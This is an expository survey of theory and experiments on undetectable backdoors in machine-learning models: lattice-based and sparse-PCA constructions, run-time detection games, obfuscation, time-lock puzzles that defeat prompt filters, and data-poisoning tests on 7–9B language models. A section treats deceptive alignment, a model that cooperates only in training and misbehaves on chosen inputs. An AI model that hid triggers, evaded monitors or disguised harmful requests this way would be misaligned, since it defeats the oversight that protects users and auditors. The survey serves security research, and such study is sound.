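In the altered model, each hidden unit's weight vector *g* comes from a different distribution, which depends on a secret vector *s*. ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an application therefore shifts every cosine by approximately an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. A unit that gave 0.8 now gives about −0.8. The weighted sum also changes sign, so a refusal becomes an approval.

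Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues assume that no efficient quantum algorithm can solve certain approximation problems on every lattice. Under that assumption, they prove that for any data and any whole number *c*, random Fourier features have a white-box undetectable backdoor. To trigger it, the company changes at most *d* to the power 1/*c* of the input's *d* entries, by a vector whose length is twice the square root of that number. For an input of a million numbers and *c* = 3, the company changes at most 100 entries, by a vector of length 20.

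The weighted sum must not be too close to zero on the original application, or the small errors in the half-turns could spoil the reversal. This condition affects whether the backdoor works on a given application, but not whether an auditor can detect it.

The company does everything else honestly. It uses the bank's data and sets the final weights by whatever method the bank prefers, including methods designed to make a model robust to small changes in its inputs. It could also prove to the bank that it carried out every step of the agreed computation. The proof would be valid, but it would help the bank only if it also covered where the random numbers came from.

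### Continuous learning with errors

The bank now faces the statistical question of whether the weight vectors in the first layer came from the ordinary Gaussian distribution or from one with a secret *s*.

Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced the underlying problem. Each sample consists of a Gaussian vector *y* with *d* entries and a number *z* between 0 and 1. In the ordinary case, *z* is random and has nothing to do with *y*. In the other case,

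*z* = γ⟨*y*, *u*⟩ + *e* (mod 1),

where *u* is a secret vector of length 1, γ is a fixed scale and *e* is a small random error. The problem is to say which kind of samples one has been given.

The backdoor uses a closely related distribution, which corresponds to the vectors *y* whose *z* is close to one half. These vectors lie in thin layers spaced 1/γ apart along the direction *u*, and they are ordinary Gaussian vectors in directions perpendicular to *u*. Researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The company's secret *s* is *u* multiplied by γ.

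When *d* = 100 and γ = 20, the layers are 0.05 apart, while the values along any direction typically range from about −2 to 2. An auditor who knew *u* could project the weight vectors onto it and see the layers immediately. But if the auditor's guess is off by only eight degrees, the projection mixes in enough ordinary Gaussian noise to blur each layer by about 0.14, nearly three times the spacing. The pattern disappears, and the auditor can't tell the nearly correct guess from a hopeless one.

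The undetectability proof is a short reduction. Suppose someone has a list of vectors and wants to know whether they are ordinary or layered. They use the vectors as the first layer of a network, train the final weights on the bank's data, and give the network to the auditor. The network has exactly the distribution of an honest model if the vectors are ordinary, and of an altered model if they are layered. The auditor therefore distinguishes the two kinds of vectors with the same advantage as the two kinds of models, so any efficient auditor with a non-negligible advantage could be used to solve the lattice problems.

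The evidence that this test is hard has improved since 2020. Bruna and colleagues gave a quantum reduction from worst-case lattice problems, valid when γ is at least 2√*d*. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) gave a direct reduction from ordinary learning with errors, without the quantum step. However, it only shows that the problem in *n* dimensions is as hard as lattice problems in √*n* dimensions, so the guarantee for 10,000 dimensions rests on the hardness of lattice problems in 100. The paper also reduces one version of the continuous problem back to learning with errors, so the difficulty of that version is closely related to that of learning with errors.

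Even a network with ten times as many hidden units would not help a bank detect the backdoor efficiently, although each extra unit provides another sample. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) points out that the reduction of Bruna and colleagues works for any number of samples.

The theorem is weaker at realistic sizes than it may appear. To keep the number of altered entries small, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hide the layers in only *d* to the power 1/*c* of the coordinates. In the million-number example, the auditor's problem has just 100 dimensions, which is small for lattice cryptography. The smallest version of ML-KEM uses 512. The theorem describes what happens as *d* grows, and at any given *d*, making the trigger less noticeable also makes the auditor's problem easier.

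The bank can also recover the secret *s* if it obtains both versions of one customer's application, by subtracting one from the other. It can then compute ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ for every hidden unit. In an unaltered model, about 2% of the results would fall within 0.01 of a whole number plus one half, while in the altered model nearly all of them would.

### Sparse PCA

The second white-box theorem of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues concerns an even simpler network. Each hidden unit computes ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ and replaces negative results with zero, as ReLU units do. The model approves an application if the average over all units exceeds a threshold, which is the only trained parameter.

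Here the weight vectors of the altered model have slightly more variance in one secret direction ν, a vector of length 1 with only *k* non-zero entries. In symbols, the auditor has to distinguish

N(0, *I*) from N(0, *I* + θνν*ᵀ*),

where N(0, *I*) is the standard Gaussian distribution and θ is the amount of extra variance. Statisticians call this problem sparse PCA, after principal component analysis, the usual method for finding the directions in which data vary most. An auditor with unlimited time could examine every possible set of *k* entries, but with *d* = 10,000 and *k* = 50 there are about 10¹³⁵ of them. The proof that no efficient method works relies on the planted clique conjecture, which says that no efficient algorithm can detect a sufficiently small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

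Adding a multiple of ν to an application raises the average output, because the extra variance makes the positive results larger while the negative ones still become zero. The company can therefore turn refusals into approvals, but not the reverse.

This theorem is much less convincing than the first. Its proof is only a sketch, and its conditions are too loose, since they let *k* be any fixed power of *d* below √*d* and allow θ to be constant. Suppose there are a million inputs and a million hidden units, with *k* = 100 and θ = 1. Each of the 100 secret entries then has a variance of 1.01 across the weight vectors, compared with 1 for every other entry. An auditor can estimate each variance with a standard error of about 0.0014, so the secret entries stand out by about seven standard errors, while the largest deviation expected by chance is around five.

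The company could evade this test by reducing θ to about 0.1, but the backdoor would then be of little use. The proof requires adding more than 1/θ times ν, so the company must add a vector over ten times as long as the application, which has length 1. In an honest network of this kind, the average output is about 0.4 times the length of the input, so anyone can raise an application's score about tenfold by making it ten times as long, without knowing ν. Knowing ν raises the score further by a factor of at most √1.1, or about 5%.

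Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues say they did not try to optimise this construction and presented it to show that their approach is general. The construction does show that the same kind of proof can start from an assumption unrelated to lattices.

### What the owner gains over an outsider

The lattice-based backdoor has a similar problem. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what its owner can do to the best an efficient outsider could do. A strength of 1 means that the secret gives no advantage. They report that the 2022 lattice-based backdoor has a strength below 1, so someone without the secret can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this.

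They do not spell out the argument, but the formula for the hidden units suggests one. The entries of each *g* are typically around 1 in size, so changing a single number in the application by 1 shifts each cosine by roughly a full turn, with a different shift for every unit. This changes the weighted sum unpredictably, and the new decision is probably close to a coin toss. An outsider could try a few of these single-number changes until one worked, whereas the company's own trigger in the earlier example changes up to 100 numbers.

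The undetectability theorem still holds, because it shows only that altered models look like honestly trained ones. But small changes to an input can easily cause the honestly trained models to make errors. A bank that tested for this weakness would have good reason to reject the model, even though the test wouldn't reveal whether the company had tampered with it.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot detect

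Both 2022 theorems also apply only to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes. That distribution gives the auditor's test a natural definition of "honest" weights, but there is no such definition for weights produced by ordinary training.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa extend the approach to deep networks, although the first layer must still consist of untouched random numbers. Their theorem has three conditions:

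1. The first layer is a table of *m* × *n* independent Gaussian numbers that turns *n* inputs into a much smaller number *m* of outputs, and training leaves it fixed.
2. The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two inputs by more than a limited factor.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values from 0 to 255 in an image.

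The second condition is the most restrictive. It rules out ordinary ReLU units, though it allows "leaky" ones, which only shrink negative numbers. It also prevents later layers from reducing the number of dimensions. This excludes most classifiers, since a network that sorts images into ten categories normally ends with ten outputs. The theorem suits embedding networks, whose outputs other software can use to compare images.

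The backdoor's owner knows a secret vector *z*, with every entry 1 or −1, that the first layer maps to nearly zero. For any input *x*, the network therefore gives nearly the same output on *x* and *x* + *z*, though inputs that far apart should normally give clearly different outputs. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa call such a pair a collision. A collision could cause a false match in a system that compares images, but unlike the loan company's backdoor, it doesn't let the owner choose the output.

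Honest networks have collisions of the same kind. In a random first layer with *n* = 100 and *m* = 10, a typical vector of 1s and −1s produces ten outputs that are each around 10 in size. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such vectors, and on average about 107 of them make all ten outputs smaller than 1/512 of that. These weak spots are present whether or not anyone has tampered with the network, so the company's only secret is where one of them is. In the thought experiment with *G*, by contrast, the company hides whether a trigger exists.

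This is why the two kinds of network can be hard to tell apart even for an auditor with unlimited computing power. The company's distribution favours each first layer in proportion to the number of such vectors it has. Relative to a layer with 100 of them, a layer with 120 is 20% more likely than it should be. If every random layer had the same number, the two distributions would be identical. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove, without any hardness assumption, that the number varies little when *m* is much smaller than *n*, so the total variation distance between honest and altered models is at most of order √(*m*/*n*), up to a logarithmic factor.

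The bound is also nearly the best possible, because a simple test achieves an advantage of order √(*m*/*n*). The auditor adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. The total is normally about *mn*, but it is about *m* lower in an altered model, because its weights have almost no component along *z*. With *n* = 1,000,000 and *m* = 100, the total is about 100 million and normally fluctuates by about 14,000. A shortfall of 100 is small compared with that fluctuation, so it gives the auditor an advantage of only about 0.003.

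That advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, because it shrinks only as the inverse of a polynomial. If a company put a backdoor in every model it sold, an auditor could in principle combine the evidence from many models. At these sizes, the combined shortfall would reach one standard deviation after about 20,000 independently trained models.

Cryptography enters only to stop other people from finding collisions. An outsider with unlimited time could search through all the vectors and would find *z* or something equally good, so the backdoor would give its owner no advantage. The proof that efficient outsiders fail has three steps:

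1. Suppose an outsider finds a collision in an altered model with some probability. Because honest and altered first layers are so close in distribution, the outsider must also succeed on honest models, with at least roughly the square of that probability. A 1% success rate on altered models implies at least about 0.01% on honest ones.
2. The later layers cannot bring distant points together, so the collision must come from the first layer. Subtracting one input from the other gives a vector of small whole numbers that the random layer almost cancels.
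3. Finding such a vector for a random layer is hard if worst-case lattice problems are hard.

The theorem needs the bi-Lipschitz condition because of the second step. Without it, an outsider might find collisions that the later layers create, and these would be unrelated to lattices.

Under the lattice assumption, the strength of the backdoor grows roughly as 2^(*n*/*m*), divided by √(*nm*) and by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances. With *n* = 1,000,000 and *m* = 100, 2^(*n*/*m*) is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the owner's advantage is enormous unless the later layers distort distances very badly.

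The paper's demonstration is nowhere near this regime. It uses an embedding network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with *n* = 784 and *m* = 256. A simple classifier using the embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the three conditions do allow a useful network. But √(256/784) is 0.57, which would allow an auditor a very large advantage, and 2 to the power 784/256 is only about 8, too small to guarantee a strength above 1. At this size, the theorem guarantees almost nothing about how detectable or useful the backdoor is.

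In separate tests on a single layer, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa planted a much stronger backdoor. With *n* = 100 and *m* = 10, the secret vector reduced the layer's output to about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three algorithms that did not know the secret reduced it to 0.03. This is only mild evidence of hardness, because they tested few algorithms and small layers. Such a strong backdoor also loses the statistical guarantee, because honest layers almost never have a vector that works so well, and an auditor with unlimited time could search for one. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa think it plausible that efficient auditors would still fail to tell backdoored models from honest ones, but leave the question open.

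## Judging one input at a time: run-time detection and filters

A bank that cannot tell whether its loan model has a backdoor can still examine each application as it arrives. A white-box auditor can easily do this for the signature backdoor by running the model's own signature check on each application, even though the auditor cannot create a trigger. Someone else supplies the trigger at run time, so the auditor only has to work out whether the honest model would have given the same answer.

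Run-time detection also lets the bank act after the attacker. Christiano and colleagues compare it to letting the defender modify the model after the attacker has. If the model only approves or refuses, a bank that recognises a trigger can reverse the decision.

### The game, move by move

Christiano and colleagues define success at this task through a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know in advance the class of functions the model comes from, such as all networks of a given size with a yes-or-no output. The attacker also knows the defender's method.

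1. The attacker chooses a distribution *D* of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. A referee draws the trigger *x\** at random from *D*.
3. The attacker sees *x\** and chooses an altered function *f\** from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on *x\**, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from *D*.
4. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the defender receives *f* and a fresh random input. On tails, the defender receives *f\** and *x\**.
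5. The defender, who has the function's full description and can label further random inputs with it, must say how the coin landed.

A defender has confidence 1 − δ if they win at least that share of games against every attacker. Guessing wins half of them.

The loan company could play this game with its checksum. After seeing *x\**, it would set the secret to the checksum of *x\** and have the altered model reverse the honest decision on every application with that checksum. With a 40-bit checksum, ε is about one in a trillion.

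The attacker must choose *f* before the referee draws *x\**. Christiano and colleagues show why with indicator functions, which each output 1 on a single *n*-bit input and 0 on all others. If all inputs were equally likely and the attacker could choose *f* after seeing *x\**, it could make *f* output 1 only on *x\** and *f\** output 1 only on some other random input. The two functions would differ on only two inputs, and *f\** would remove the unusual output that *f* has at *x\**. On heads, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with an unrelated random input. On tails, the defender would receive a pair with the same distribution, so no amount of computation would beat guessing.

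In the real game, the attacker fixes *f* first, for example as the function that outputs 1 only on *a*. The trigger *x\** is almost never *a*, so *f* outputs 0 on it and *f\** must output 1. The only function in the class that does this is the one that outputs 1 only on *x\**. The defender can therefore answer "tails" whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input, and will be wrong with probability only 2⁻ⁿ.

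### A defender with unlimited computing

How often the defender can win depends on how flexible the class is. Learning theorists measure flexibility by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "approve if income is at least *t*" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule approves the lower of two incomes and refuses the higher. Rules that approve incomes between two limits have VC dimension 2. They can produce all four patterns on two incomes, but on three they cannot approve the lowest and highest while refusing the middle one.

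Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension *d*, the best possible confidence is 1 − Θ(*d*ε), or one half if that is larger. Here Θ means "up to a constant factor". They show that the best confidence lies between 1 − 15*d*ε and 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2.

The defender's method is to predict what *f* would answer on the supplied input:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the supplied function.
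2. Predict the answer on the supplied input from those labels alone. An algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, given *m* − 1 labelled examples, errs with probability at most *d*/*m*.
3. Repeat with fresh random inputs, take a majority vote, and answer "tails" if the majority disagrees with the supplied function.

If *d* = 100 and ε = 1/100,000, each prediction uses 20,000 labelled inputs and is wrong at most 0.5% of the time when the labels come from *f*. On tails the labels come from *f\**, and the chance that at least one of the 20,000 differs from *f*'s label is up to 20%. Using more examples would make each prediction more accurate but increase this risk. Voting limits the effect of bad labels because each vote uses independent inputs. With 2,000 votes, the probability that bad labels affect a quarter or more of them is below one in 20,000.

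Voting does not reduce the 0.5% error, because the algorithm may fail on the same input every time. An average error of 0.5% could make the majority wrong on up to 1% of inputs. On tails, bad labels may already have spoiled almost a quarter of the votes, so the majority could be wrong on up to 2%. Averaging the two cases gives a failure rate of up to 1.5%, or a confidence of about 98.5%. The proof needs the trigger *x\** to be random here because the 0.5% is an average over inputs from *D*, and an attacker who could choose *x\** would pick an input on which the predictions fail.

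No method could exceed 99.95% in this example. The attacker takes 100 inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, gives 99 of them probability ε each, and gives the last one the rest. The original function has random answers on the 99, and the altered one reverses the answer on *x\**. A random pattern with one answer reversed is still a random pattern, so a defender who receives one of the 99 can only guess.

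Ordinary networks have a very large VC dimension. According to *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017), it grows as *WL* log *W* for networks with *W* weights in *L* layers, including those with ReLU units. For a million weights in ten layers, that is about 200 million, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee is then better than guessing only if ε is below about one in six billion. The 40-bit checksum has an ε well below that, which gives a confidence of about 99.7%. The guarantee is this strong because the triggers are so rare, which the company intended as a way to defeat random testing.

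But the defender would have to label about 220 billion applications for each vote, and the prediction algorithm takes exponential time. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also notes that VC-dimension bounds are loose at the size of current language models, so a real defence could need a quite different amount of data.

### Sampling nearby models

Christiano and colleagues describe another method that does not retrain anything. The defender draws a single random function *h* from the neighbourhood of the supplied function *f′*, with probability proportional to

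*P*(*h*) · exp(−*m*|*h* − *f′*|),

where *P* is a starting distribution over the class and |*h* − *f′*| is the share of inputs on which the two functions disagree. The defender answers "tails" if *h* and *f′* disagree on the supplied input.

This works because *f* and *f\** have nearly the same neighbours. Since they differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, no *h* is more than exp(2*m*ε) times as likely to be drawn near one as near the other. With *m* = 1/ε, that factor is about 7.4. If functions near *f* rarely get *x\** wrong, functions near *f\** rarely do either, so their disagreement with *f\** on *x\** usually exposes it. The guarantee is a logarithmic factor weaker than the one from voting, but the method needs only one draw. Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating it by adding random noise to the weights.

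Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) built a working detector along similar lines in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They sample many slightly different versions of the trained weights and record how well each version reproduces the model's original answer to the new input and how well it performs on a set of trusted inputs. If the model handles the new input in its usual way, the two measures should rise and fall together across the versions.

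They tested this on backdoored language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. In every test, the detector rated a random trigger as more suspicious than a random ordinary input at least 98% of the time. For one model that had been trained to make its internal activations look normal on triggers, the rate was almost 100%, compared with 91% for the best detector that reads activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argued that flagging abnormal internal processing mainly requires better ways of splitting a network into separate mechanisms. These results suggest that simple backdoors can be detected without them.

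These results provide little evidence about cryptographic backdoors, because the triggers were a fixed tag or a biography of a software engineer, and the models learned them through ordinary fine-tuning. The detector was also much weaker on image models when only 0.1% of the training data carried the trigger. When it had to judge inputs one at a time, it averaged 0.63 at best on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit. It takes more compute than reading activations, and it needs inputs for which the user trusts both the answer and the way the model reached it.

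### Efficient defenders and obfuscation

A defender with realistic computing power needs a faster way to predict *f*. The standard definition of efficient learning is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if some algorithm, given random labelled examples from any distribution, almost always finds a rule that is wrong on only a small share of inputs. The algorithm must run in time polynomial in the input length and in one over the permitted error and failure rates. Christiano and colleagues use such an algorithm in the voting method to show that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, provided ε is smaller than one over some polynomial.

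The converse is false, at least if everyone can query a box that computes a random function. A counterexample is a class of 2ⁿ functions, each of which sends its own key to the box along with the input. No efficient learner can predict their outputs. But any two of them almost certainly differ on about half of uniformly random inputs, so the attacker cannot find an *f\** that rarely differs from *f*, and the defender wins by always answering "heads".

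This victory is rather trivial, so Christiano and colleagues also give each function one exception, written openly in its description. The attacker can now always make a legal move by placing the exception at *x\**, but the defender can see it there just by reading the description. They conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the box if one-way functions exist.

For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when *f\** differs from *f* on a single input out of 2ⁿ. This limit is purely computational. Circuits with billion-bit descriptions have a VC dimension of at most a billion, so with 100-bit inputs a defender with unlimited computing power would lose only about once in 10²⁰ games.

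The proof uses a pseudorandom function whose key its owner can "puncture" at one input. The punctured key computes the function on every other input, but the output on the punctured input still looks random to someone who has only that key. The function of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali allows this because, at each input bit, it keeps one half of a pseudorandom generator's output and discards the other. For a 100-bit input *x\**, the punctured key consists of the 100 halves discarded when computing the function on *x\**. Any other input first differs from *x\** at some bit, and the half discarded at that bit is enough to finish the computation.

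The attacker uses this to build two programs, and the proof adds a third between them:

- The original program contains the full key.
- The middle program contains the key punctured at *x\**, with the correct answer on *x\** written in.
- The altered program contains the same punctured key, with the opposite answer written in.

The defender sees only obfuscated versions of the programs. The original and middle programs compute the same function, so an efficient defender cannot tell them apart. The middle and altered programs differ in one hardcoded bit, and the correct bit looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. A defender who could tell these two apart could be used to break the pseudorandom function, so no efficient defender can tell the original program from the altered one. The supplied input does not help, since it is random in both cases. The proof needs the middle program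 because indistinguishability obfuscation only protects programs that behave identically, and the original and altered programs do not.

The theorem shows that some circuits are indefensible, but the circuits it uses are unlike those used for practical tasks. Even before the backdoor is inserted, the function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, which would be unsuitable for judging loans. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* adds that backdoors built with this kind of obfuscation remain far from practical.

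The attacker must also be able to write the function directly. Kaneko argues that the obstacle to detection disappears when the model learns the trigger rule only from the labels of poisoned training data. A defender with equally many labelled examples could then run the same training procedure and recover the rule. The defender would still have to obtain those examples, including some with triggers.

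### Counting questions in a decision tree

A class can also be defended without learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after *k* checks receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. Christiano and colleagues defend small trees by counting the checks the tree makes on the supplied input, which takes about as long as running the tree once.

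Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99% confidence. The defender flags any input that needs 17 or more questions to reach a leaf. Each leaf that deep receives fewer than one in 100,000 random inputs, so false alarms occur on less than 1% of random inputs.

Suppose *f\** differs from *f* on fewer than one input in ten billion. At least 99% of the time, *f* needs at most 16 questions for *x\**. Let *b* be the number that *f\** needs. Every input that matches *x\** on all the bits in both sets of questions gets the same answer from each function as *x\** does, so *f* and *f\** disagree on all of these inputs. They make up at least 2^−(16 + *b*) of all inputs. This share must be less than one in ten billion, so *b* is at least 18 and the defender flags *x\**. The attacker needs a long chain of questions to isolate so few inputs and change their answer.

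Learning a tree takes much more work. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes an efficient method for learners who can choose their own queries. A defender who has the tree can answer those queries themselves. From random examples alone, the fastest method cited by *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) takes more than polynomial time, with *n* raised to a power proportional to log *s* for a tree with *s* leaves and inputs of *n* bits. Counting questions requires only the supplied input, but the proof needs the input's bits to be independent, and the fields of a loan application are not.

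Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the function reached its answer. It does not extend easily to formulas made of "and" and "or" gates. An obvious attempt would flag inputs that produce a rare pattern at some gate. Thomas Read found a counterexample, which for four bits compares

*f* = *x*₄*x*₃ and *f\** = ((*x*₁ ∨ *x*₄*x*₂)*x*₂ ∨ *x*₄*x*₃)*x*₃,

where ∨ means "or" and a product means "and". Multiplying out the second formula gives *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ ∨ *x*₄*x*₃, which differs from the first only on the input 1110. Longer versions also differ on just one input, yet every gate in them receives each possible pattern at least an eighth of the time. A defender could multiply out this formula and find the rare term, but nobody knows whether there is an efficient defence for formulas in general.

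### A model that behaves well only in training

Christiano and colleagues study this game mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. In the analogy, *D* is the distribution of training inputs, *f* is a fully cooperative model, *f\** is the deceptive one, and *x\** is an input on which it misbehaves. Run-time detection suits this problem because developers can monitor a model in use. A small ε is also a reasonable assumption, since training would tend to correct a model that misbehaved often.

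The weak point is the random trigger, because training doesn't pick an input at random and then fit the misbehaviour to it. The inputs on which a deceptive model misbehaves would depend on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. The voting method assumes that random samples mostly miss the inputs where *f* and *f\** differ, and that a freshly trained model gives the honest answer on *x\**. If ordinary training produced the deception, training again might reproduce it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this and consider mechanistic defences more promising. Whatever process the model uses to infer that it is no longer in training should be active on *x\** and inactive on most training inputs, so a detector might recognise it.

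They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the obfuscated circuits in their theorem, although trained networks are hard to read in a looser sense. Developers can also observe the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot do. In the obfuscation proof, this would be like giving the defender the unpunctured key. The defender could then compute the correct answer on *x\** and immediately see that *f\** gives the opposite.

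### Filters that have less time than the model

A prompt filter reads each prompt before a language model does and decides whether to pass it on. The defenders in the game may run for longer than the model they examine, but a filter usually can't, because it is useful only if it takes much less compute to run than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no such filter works.

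Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long time to solve, however many processors work on them at once. In a version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the solver starts from a number *r* and squares it *t* times modulo *N*. With *r* = 2, *N* = 77 and *t* = 10, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so can reduce exponents modulo 6 × 10 = 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, which is 4 modulo 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. If *t* were a trillion, the maker's work would barely grow, but the solver would have to do a trillion squarings one after another.

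The theorem assumes that nobody can greatly speed up the squarings without knowing the factors. It starts from any model that takes about *t* steps per token (a word or part of a word) and any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. There is then an altered model, and a source of disguised harmful prompts, with three properties:

1. The altered model responds to a disguised prompt almost exactly as the original would to the harmful prompt inside it.
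2. It behaves like the original on all but a small share of harmless prompts.
3. For some constant *c* between 0 and 1, no filter that takes far fewer than *tᶜ* steps has more than a small advantage at telling disguised prompts from harmless ones.

In effect, the harmful request is locked in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not.

How far the theorem applies depends on the constant *c*. If *c* were one half, a model that takes a trillion steps would defeat filters that take far fewer than a million, but the theorem would not cover a filter that does a tenth of the model's work. The theorem also limits the filter's advantage only to one over a polynomial, so the disguised prompts are not computationally undetectable in the usual sense. A quantum computer that could factor *N* would solve the puzzle quickly. Newer time-lock puzzles rely on learning with errors instead,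 but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with those.

Two further theorems show that every polynomial-time filter has only negligible advantage, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker. In the first, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. In the second, the attacker uses the model's public key, which the filter may also know, and the theorem assumes that public-key encryption exists.

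Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main theorem is contrived, but they argue that cryptographic weaknesses have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. The comparison is only partly convincing, because those contracts already contained a flaw, whereas somebody would have to build one into the model.

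A filter could check the model's answers instead of the prompts. Ball and colleagues prove that this approach also has a limit, even for filters with more computing power than the model. But for the proof they define their own measure of harm, under which a text is harmful because of a locked message hidden in it. The result shows that harm can be infeasible to recognise if it may depend on the text in any way. It has little bearing on answers whose harm a competent reader could see, and Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are easy to build in such cases.

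They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, that black-box access is not enough, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. The main theorem does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but they ask how anyone would align such a filter, and why anyone who had done so would still need the untrusted model.

Reading the model's weights would help a filter under the secret-key theorem but not under the main theorem. In the secret-key theorem the key is part of the model, so a filter that could read it would decrypt the prompts as easily as the model does. In the main theorem the altered model contains no secret, and the limit applies even to a fast filter whose builders have read every weight, because the filter lacks the time to solve the puzzle. A monitor that watched the model's internal state while the model ran would not need to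 solve the puzzle, because the model would already have done so.

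## Where the proofs' premises fail, and what an auditor can do without detection

The attackers in the theorems can write a signature check into the loan model, choose its random numbers, or pick the altered function. Many real attackers can only slip bad examples into a training set and wait for someone else to train on them. Because these attackers don't control the training, the model may not learn the rule they intended.

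### Installing a rule through labels

Kaneko proves that an attacker who works only through labelled data cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for others to learn. The attacker has a secret rule *V* that labels each input as a trigger or not. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution *D*, labels them with *V*, and pairs every trigger with a fixed bad response. A public training procedure then produces the model. The architecture, settings, initial weights and random choices must not depend on *V*, but the attacker may choose *D* to suit *V* and may run the training.

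Suppose the attack works, so that on fresh inputs from *D* the model misbehaves on at least 95% of triggers and at most 5% of other inputs. An auditor can then learn the rule in three steps:

1. Collect as many inputs from *D*, correctly labelled as triggers or not, as the attacker used.
2. Run the attacker's training procedure on them, which produces a second backdoored model.
3. To predict whether a new input is a trigger, give it to the second model and see whether that model misbehaves.

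The second model comes from the same distribution as the attacker's, so it normally has the same error rates, and the auditor's predictions are wrong on at most 5% of inputs. The procedure that installs the rule is therefore also an efficient way to learn it. No efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function, so no efficient procedure of this kind can install one as a trigger rule.

The proof needs the limit on false alarms because a model that gave the bad response to every input would respond to every trigger, but its responses would contain no information about the rule.

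A secret key does not help the attacker. If the model receives the key in its instructions at run time, a white-box auditor can read it there. Otherwise the key can reach the weights only through the labels, and the theorem applies. Kaneko extends the argument to poisoned preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better), as long as the attacker could compute the pairs from labelled inputs.

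The theorem does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers, use the secret to craft the training inputs themselves, or have the model call an outside service. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these methods, including the white-box constructions based on random features.

### Two secret rules on four language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker held a secret list of the same length, multiplied the two lists entry by entry, added the products and kept the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

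In the easy version, the secret list had a single 1 and fifteen 0s, so the rule only checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 entries were random. A smaller example, with the secret (3, 7) and remainders after dividing by 10, shows why this is harder. The input (4, 5) gives 3 × 4 + 7 × 5 = 47, which leaves 7 and counts as a trigger. Raising the first number by 1 gives 3 × 5 + 7 × 5 = 50, which leaves 0 and does not count as a trigger.

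The attacker trained each model on 10,000 triggers, 10,000 non-triggers, and a larger amount of ordinary data. The auditor trained a copy of the same starting model on the same number of labelled examples, but to answer yes or no to whether an input was a trigger instead of giving the bad response. The table gives each model's accuracy on new inputs. Triggers and non-triggers count equally, so guessing scores 50%.

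| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: auditor | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Both rules were secret, but the models learned only the easy one, and the auditor recovered it about as well as the attacker had installed it. Models trained on the hard rule scored 82% to 87% on their training examples because they had memorised many of the labels, but they had learned nothing that applied to new inputs.

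The hard rule is a version of learning with errors, but 16 numbers are far too few for the usual cryptographic assumption to apply. Ordinary fine-tuning failed to find the rule in the experiment, but another efficient method might succeed at this size.

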